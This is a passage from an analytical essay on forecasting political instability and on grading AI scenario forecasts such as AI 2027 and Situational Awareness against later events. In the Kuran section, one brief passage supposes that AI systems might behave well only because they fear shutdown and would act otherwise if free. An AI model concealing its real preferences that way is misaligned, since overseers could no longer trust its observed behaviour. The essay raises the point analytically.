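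Bueno de Mesquita answered the first objection by listing the questions, which are plainly harder than predicting the weather in Phoenix. But the dates of the CIA forecasts are classified, so outsiders can't rescore them. He also pointed to hundreds of published forecasts that anyone can check.

One published example allows a small test of the objection about averages. European governments had to decide how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Four wanted a delay of four years, three wanted seven and three wanted ten. The average, weighted by each country's influence and interest, was 7.4 years. The model predicted 8.35, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer, and the actual delay was 8.83. Both of the model's predictions were much closer than the average, but Bueno de Mesquita published the example after the outcome was known.

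In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, three Australian defence researchers, Scholz, Calbert and Smith, tried to rebuild the model from his publications. They broadly reproduced the car example, with a first-round answer of 8.4 years, but their version never settled on an answer. It gave 9.9 years after the second round, 7.4 after the sixth and 9.6 after the eighth. The results also depended heavily on an arbitrary setting for how likely a party is to keep its position when nobody challenges it. For another published example, their results were very different from his. They may have misread his method, since he has never released the code, but they concluded that it was too early for others to adopt the model.

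Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, reports that the model he built to replace his earlier one beat its competitors in most tests on European Union decisions. In a task much closer to judging stability, he also used it to predict, from 1980 data alone, how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. Assuming that nothing would change gave better predictions until about 1990, after which the model did better by a growing margin.

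This is encouraging for anyone who wants to forecast decades ahead, but it isn't a forecast made in 1980. Bueno de Mesquita designed the newer model nearly thirty years later, when everyone knew that democracy had spread. Assuming no change was also easy to beat, because dozens of countries changed in the same direction over the period. A harder test would have compared the model with a guess that every country would become slightly more democratic.

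### Forecasting instability directly

Since the 1990s, the CIA has also funded a group of academics, now called the Political Instability Task Force, to forecast which countries will have serious political crises. Jack Goldstone and colleagues described the group's main model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), which covers civil wars, collapses of democracy and other serious crises between 1955 and 2003. The model was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing countries that were two years away from such a crisis from countries that stayed stable.

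The forecasting model uses only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours are at war, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. The type of government matters most. Full democracies and full autocracies were fairly stable, while partial democracies split into hostile factions were the least stable.

According to Hot Air's *The CIA has a team of clairvoyants* (2016), the Task Force watches 167 countries and forecasts from six months to two years ahead. Its director, Monty Marshall, said such models were "stuck at about 80 percent accuracy". The conflict researcher Thomas Chadefaux observes the same limit across the field, using a measure of how well a model ranks countries by risk. A score of 0.8 means that, given a country heading for a crisis and one that isn't, the model ranks the first as riskier 80% of the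 time.

Because crises are rare, a model with 80% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that three of the 167 countries enter a crisis each year, and that the model correctly classifies 80% of those that do and 80% of those that don't. Over ten years it would catch 24 of the 30 crises but raise about 328 false alarms, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. Someone who predicted stability for every country every year would be right 98% of the time but miss every crisis. Similarly, a scenario writer who predicts that a treaty will survive next year will usually be right, even if the treaty is fragile.

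The model is still valuable because, with these numbers, a country on its list is about fifteen times as likely to enter a crisis as one that isn't. Chadefaux also notes that accuracy doesn't fall quickly as forecasts look further ahead, which suggests that lasting conditions matter more than the events that set a crisis off. If the same is true of an AI treaty, an analyst should spend more time studying who can inspect whom and less time imagining the incident that ends it.

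### Why the Soviet collapse surprised almost everyone

In 1980 the sociologist Randall Collins argued from lasting conditions of this kind that the Soviet Union would decline. He published the argument in 1986 as a chapter of *Weberian Sociological Theory*. He held that states grow when they have more resources than their neighbours and enemies on only a few sides. The Soviet Union had lost both advantages by expanding. It had to guard long borders against rivals who together were richer and more populous, and Collins expected the cost to weaken the government at home. He also expected the country to break up along the borders of its national republics, as it did in 1991.

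Collins didn't predict the year, and he expected the decline to take decades. A forecast that allows so much time can succeed partly by luck. If 1% of empires end each year, 39% will end within fifty years. People also picked out his forecast after it succeeded, from among many about the Soviet Union. But Collins gave his reasons in advance, and he was right about how the Soviet Union would collapse as well as that it would, so his theory deserves some credit.

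Most experts had no such success. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, writing for Cato Unbound, say that almost all the best minds in governments, universities and intelligence agencies have repeatedly failed to foresee such surprises. Many then explained their errors away. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, recalled that American liberals had been sure Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent, but neither side learned much from being wrong.

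The economist Timur Kuran thinks revolutions will keep surprising people, because people under a repressive government hide what they want. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he imagines ten citizens deciding whether to protest in public. One protests whatever happens, and each of the others will join only once a certain share of the population is protesting, ranging from 20% to 100%. Since only 10% are protesting, nobody joins, and the government looks secure.

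Now suppose that the second citizen has a bad day and needs to see only 10% of citizens protesting before she joins. She joins, which makes 20% and brings in the third citizen, whose protest brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. The two societies differ only in one person's private feelings, and neither outsiders nor the citizens themselves could have told them apart the day before. When pollsters in early 1990 asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected the revolution, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise and 5% said they had expected it.

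Kuran and Collins are compatible if they answer different questions. A theory like Collins's may show that a government's yearly risk of collapse is rising, while Kuran explains why nobody can predict the year of the collapse.

Kuran's argument also applies to treaties. Several governments may privately want to leave an AI agreement, and each may stay only because the others do. Inspectors would report full compliance until one government left and the rest followed. The same could be true of AI systems that behave well because they expect people to shut them down otherwise. In both cases, good behaviour is weak evidence of what the governments or AI systems would do if they felt free to choose.

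### How much carries over to AGI

The track records of these methods come from events that happen often and resolve quickly. Goldstone and colleagues had nearly fifty years of data on most of the world's countries. Green could find out what the nurses had agreed. Nobody has yet seen a post-AGI arrangement begin or end, and claims about its stability often cover thirty years or more. *Limits of Prediction* (2019), an analyst's essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, says that individuals and teams can improve their judgement about many future events, but that for a wholly new development or a long period of change, even the most experienced analyst "regresses to throwing darts".

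A statistical model can also fail without warning when the world changes. If machines did all the work in a rich, fully democratic country where children rarely die and the neighbours are at peace, Goldstone and colleagues' model would rate that country among the safest in the world. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about it because its government would no longer need its citizens. The model can't settle this disagreement, because governments needed people in all of its data.

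The older methods are more useful for the early parts of a scenario. Role-players, former negotiators and bargaining models have been fairly accurate on questions like whether China would accept an offer to inspect data centres. An analyst could describe the offer, list the possible replies, have ten or more groups role-play the negotiation, and compare their decisions with what experts say about similar talks. The analyst should write down the forecast before the real governments reply, so that others can score it.

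The instability models can also help estimate how long a scenario will last. A treaty may depend on a government that could fall to a coup or civil war in the next two years for reasons unrelated to AI. The probability of such a fall is one of the few inputs to a post-AGI forecast that can be based on a long historical record, at least until AGI changes how governments keep power.

A new treaty's track record will build slowly. It adds one year of evidence each year, while the Task Force gets 167 country-years. Suppose an analyst thinks a new treaty is equally likely to have a 1% or a 5% chance of failing each year. If the treaty survives for ten years, the analyst should be only about 60% sure that the lower figure is right.

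## How accurate AI scenarios have been so far

Most of the scenarios tested above have no dates or are set in 2028 or later, so nobody can grade them yet. Two other well-known scenarios, AI 2027 (April 2025) and *Situational Awareness* (2024), made predictions about 2025 and 2026. *Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI.

### The grades for AI 2027

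In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed a scenario they had helped write. They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

The 65% is an average of multipliers. A measure gets a multiplier of 1 if it moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 if it took twelve months to reach a level that the scenario had it reach in six. The average can then be used to adjust the scenario's later dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 32 to 51 months, which is between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

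But the measures didn't all move at the same speed, as these four examples show.

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | by June | by October |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

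SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real problems in software. The best score was about 72% when AI 2027 came out, and by the middle of the year it had risen by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The leading company's predicted lead is harder to grade. One reader pointed out that Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't name the company, and that different companies were ahead in different areas. A close race would matter for stability because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes the biggest risks when it knows a rival is just behind.

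The overall grade depends on how the graders average the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

As a simplified example, suppose seven predictions about computing power all score 100%, and eight others, in four categories of two, all score 50%. The average prediction scores 73%, but the average category scores 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because they are less sure about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. That is a good reason, but graders should choose the method before they see the results.

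A wrong starting point can also distort a grade. AI 2027's prediction of how much AI would speed up the companies' own software research scored only 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was so low mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of the speedup, not how fast it was growing. After AI 2027 came out, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The forecasters then lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for late 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. The AI Futures Project (2026) therefore thinks the grade is arguably too harsh, since AI did become more useful over the year.

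METR also measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. This length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the AI 2027 team's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error. Progress was therefore either roughly on schedule or about a third slower than forecast, depending on which curve is used.

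The qualitative grades are weaker evidence. The writers correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users in 2025 while coding agents began to change programmers' work. But they acknowledge that other passages were already true when published. Many are also hard to mark wrong because they use words like "increasingly".

### The August update

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. They use 75% as a single figure. At that pace, AI would reach the point in mid-2027 where a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. At 60%, it would get there in early 2028.

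The rise from 65% to 75% reflects both faster progress and changes in the grading. Lifland and colleagues dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where AI 2027 had been much too optimistic. They also graded the speedup inside companies separately from the speedup available to the public. Even so, they had other evidence that progress was accelerating. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

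By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to Lifland and colleagues. These medians span more than two years, even though the three worked on the same update. The AI Futures Project had not published a newer grading by early November. One of the writers told a reader that OpenAI's Astra model had not affected the August forecasts, so the 75% may already be too low.

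The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its numerical predictions. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority. Lifland and colleagues had seen no sign of this by August, though they say they aren't experts on China. They thought the scenario was basically right that Chinese models would be about six months behind, since one analysis put the gap at four months. They also doubted that the leading companies were as secure as the scenario described, because AI agents could still get past their defences.

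AI 2027 made its largest numerical error on public attention, predicting that AI would become a much bigger public issue than the chosen survey shows. One reader argued that the prediction has nothing to do with how fast AI improves, and a writer agreed that they perhaps should have left it out. Removing it would raise the measured pace but also remove one of the few predictions about society.

### An outside view of AI 2027

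Staff at the forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to the original AI 2027 timelines, but they expected slower progress than the main writers did because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. They are not fully independent of the project, but they had less reason than the main writers to judge the scenario favorably.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found several close parallels between the AI 2027 scenario and the year after its publication. In the scenario, the American military contracts directly with the leading AI company in early 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The scenario also has an AI become a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code and browse the web. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws on its own. It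 said this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so the scenario got the cause right as well as the outcome.

Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, people who sympathise with AI safety lose influence or their jobs inside a company in May 2027. In February 2026, the American defence secretary declared all of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused terms the Pentagon wanted, and a federal judge blocked the decision. Concern about safety was treated as disloyalty in both cases, but the people and the acts were different.

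FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to grade because nobody can count how many of its details were right. A reviewer looking for parallels in a long story will find some, and may pay less attention to passages that match nothing. FutureSearch did notice that China, which plays a major role in the scenario, had done little that was publicly known. Its reviewer called the parallels "unnerving" but moved the forecast for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

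### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Kokotajlo had published a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. AI 2027 says the earlier scenario got many things wrong but, more than a year before ChatGPT, correctly predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping chip export controls, and AI that reasons step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the 2021 scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

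Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write AI 2027, so his praise isn't independent. It is also an overall impression, which can be favorable even when many details are wrong. But the prediction of export controls is a notable success, because it depended on a government adopting a new policy.

### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Aschenbrenner built his forecast mainly by extending trends. He expected the computing power used to train leading models to grow about 3.2-fold each year. Better algorithms would add as much again, and so would improvements in how people use and adapt the models. On this basis, he thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

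Delisle (2025) checked Aschenbrenner's predictions after one year and found that the data roughly supported the overall pace. Four large technology companies planned to invest about $320 billion in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. Aschenbrenner's trend implied about $300 billion worldwide. The largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips instead of about 300,000, and revenue grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner had predicted.

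The evidence was too imprecise to test some of these forecasts well. Delisle estimates that better algorithms could have added from 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 1.6 to 6.3. Aschenbrenner's figure lies near the middle of that range, but many other forecasts would also fall within it.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviewed eight predictions in June 2026. Three were on track: model abilities, growth in computing power combined with better algorithms, and investment. Two were still open, AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and a formal American government project to build AGI. Two more, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, were too far off to grade.

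The scorecard marks one prediction as wrong. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind because the leading companies would keep their best methods secret. By mid-2026, Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen were only about three to six months behind the leaders and much cheaper.

This error affects Aschenbrenner's geopolitical argument. He wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets like military secrets so that it could turn its advantage in computing power into a lasting lead over China. If China can build or download a similar model within months, secrecy only delays China. More countries and companies would then be able to build dangerous systems, and a treaty among the leaders would have to deal with all of them.

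One reader of the scorecard replied that open models were still far behind, and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had an advantage worth protecting. The scorecard's author answered that being first doesn't stop others from following. Both may be right, because a lead of three to six months is too short to support a permanent advantage if progress is steady, but could be decisive if AI starts improving itself very quickly. The wrong forecast therefore weakens the argument for secrecy more than the argument that states will race.

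Readers of an earlier evaluation, *How did Leo do* (Harris, 2026), disagreed about whether that race had begun. The evaluation, from March, found that AI revenue was Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, at no more than $60 billion a year against the $100 billion he predicted for mid-2026. One reader saw no sign of an arms race with China, since Chinese companies lacked competitive chips and mostly learned from other companies' models. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive, but noted that their funding was tiny by American standards and that their government was discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. A government that wanted to win a race to AGI above all else would probably have welcomed the chips.

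The two evaluations are less independent than they look. Claude, Anthropic's AI, did most of the analysis for Harris and much of the research for the scorecard, which also builds on discussions of Harris's post. If Claude misread a source, the same error could easily appear in both.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) separated Aschenbrenner's technical predictions from his political ones. By 21 May 2026, most of the technical ones had come true or were on track, including models that think for longer before they answer and a shortage of electricity for data centres. Most of the political ones had not. The leading companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition to develop AGI. The American government had loosened its export controls, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten.

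Dubach's explanation is that scenarios with specific dates predict well when a process follows a regular trend, such as growth in computing power, and fail when it depends on elections and coalitions. This is plausible, and China's role in AI 2027 fits it. But Dubach drew the rule from one essay after seeing the results, and some of Aschenbrenner's political deadlines run to 2028 or later. The export controls that Kokotajlo foresaw in 2021 also don't fit the rule well.

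### Forecasts made without a story

Finding out whether stories help requires comparing them with forecasts made without a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had limited experience in AI. Half expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030, so they shared many of the AI 2027 writers' expectations. The table gives the survey's median forecasts.

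| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; experts' reference score is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
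| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI performance well on most tests of ability but were less accurate about effects in the world. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected public concern to rise far more than it did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

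The survey and AI 2027 forecast several of the same things, and AI 2027 did clearly better on revenue. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and overestimated public attention. Their OSWorld forecasts are harder to compare, because AI 2027 predicted 65% for the middle of 2025 and the survey 60% for the end of the year. AI 2027 came within about 10% of OpenAI's revenue, while the survey's total for three companies was 47% too low. But the survey gave respondents a starting figure that was months out of date. If they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, which is still 37% too low. AI 2027 therefore probably deserves some credit, though its writers also had more recent data.

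A story can cover events that nobody thought to ask about. The survey had no question on whether the Pentagon would threaten an AI company, but AI 2027 had to describe how the government would treat the leading company for its story to work. The survey's advantage is that every forecast has a result, so nobody can quietly skip the ones that failed.

Other forecasts that don't tell a story have had mixed results. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. It is hard to compare this record with that of AI 2027, because the questions were different and may have been easier or harder.

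The direction of the errors also changes from year to year. AI 2027 mostly overestimated progress in 2025. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in January 2026 and reports that one, about the length of software tasks AI could complete, already looked too cautious by early March. Someone who expected slower progress because of 2025 would have done badly in 2026.

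### Which practices deserve the credit?

AI 2027 combines several practices that might explain its successes. Its writers gave dates and numbers, extended trends, wrote the story one step at a time, ran role-play exercises and drew on the experience of people who had worked at AI companies. Aschenbrenner also gave dates, extended trends and had worked at a leading company, but he argued for a conclusion rather than working through each party's moves. Many of the survey's forecasters also extended trends but did not write a story.

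These cases don't show which practice helped. Five practices can be combined in 32 ways, and the three cases cover three of them. The cases also differ in other ways, including the date and subject of the forecasts. All three did fairly well on technical progress, which suggests that extending trends may have been enough to predict it. None of the gradings compares AI 2027 with a version written without role-play, so we don't know how role-play affected the scenario's accuracy. The experiments on strikes and treaties give a better reason to use role-play than AI 2027's record does.

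Dates and numbers make a forecast's errors visible, though they may not make it more accurate. A scenario that says AI will "transform the economy in the coming years" is too vague to score. The scored scenarios are therefore an unusual group, written by people willing to make predictions that could publicly be proved wrong.

Famous scenarios are also a selected sample. If fifty people each write a scenario and each has a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance that at least one does is 92%. People then remember that one and forget the others. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions about AI. Five had reached a verdict by August, and only one of those had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but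 they are a reminder that bold forecasts about AI often fail.

Selection bias is a serious problem for *What 2026 Looks Like*, which became well known partly because its predictions did well. It is a smaller problem for *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo was already known for his forecasts when he wrote it, and many people were ready to check it. If the success of his 2021 forecast had been pure luck, *AI 2027* would probably have done worse than it has.

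### What the graders have checked about the parties' behaviour

Nearly every graded prediction is about the speed of progress, the abilities of AI or the money behind it. The table lists the main predictions about what companies and governments would do.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American military contracts directly with the leading AI company | AI 2027 | Yes, with Anthropic and OpenAI | FutureSearch |
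| The government threatens to use emergency powers over AI companies | AI 2027 | Partly: the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, but to remove its safeguards | FutureSearch |
| The leading company keeps a dangerous model to itself | AI 2027 | Partly: Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations | FutureSearch |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | AI 2027 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
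| The American government takes over the leading companies by 2027–28 | *Situational Awareness* | Not by May 2026; deadline still open | Dubach |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | *Situational Awareness* | Not by May 2026 | Dubach |
| The United States tightens export controls | *Situational Awareness* | No, it loosened them | Dubach |
| China catches up by stealing American secrets | *Situational Awareness* | It narrowed the gap mainly by other means; theft could remain secret | Dubach |

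The predictions that came true, at least in part, mostly concern how one government and one company would treat each other. Predictions about China and cooperation between countries have been less accurate. Both scenarios assumed that the Chinese government would soon see AGI as a race it had to win, but its public behaviour so far gives little evidence of this. Many of the games used to test a treaty start from the same assumption. If China wants AGI less than the scenarios assume, it may have less to gain by cheating on a treaty, but also less reason to make concessions to get one.

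Even the successful predictions concern single decisions, whereas a stability claim is about whether parties keep to an arrangement year after year. The closest this record comes to testing such a claim is the history of American export controls. The Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of AI chips to most countries, in May 2025, about four months after the previous administration issued it. In December, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip in return for 25% of the revenue. The government thus loosened a policy that Aschenbrenner considered vital to national security because the president had changed and there was money to be made.

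Nobody has tested a claim about a post-AGI equilibrium, because no post-AGI arrangement has existed yet. Plan A gives its deal a 48% chance of failing within ten years, but that forecast can be tested only if governments adopt the deal. Even then, a single success or failure would fit the forecast almost equally well.
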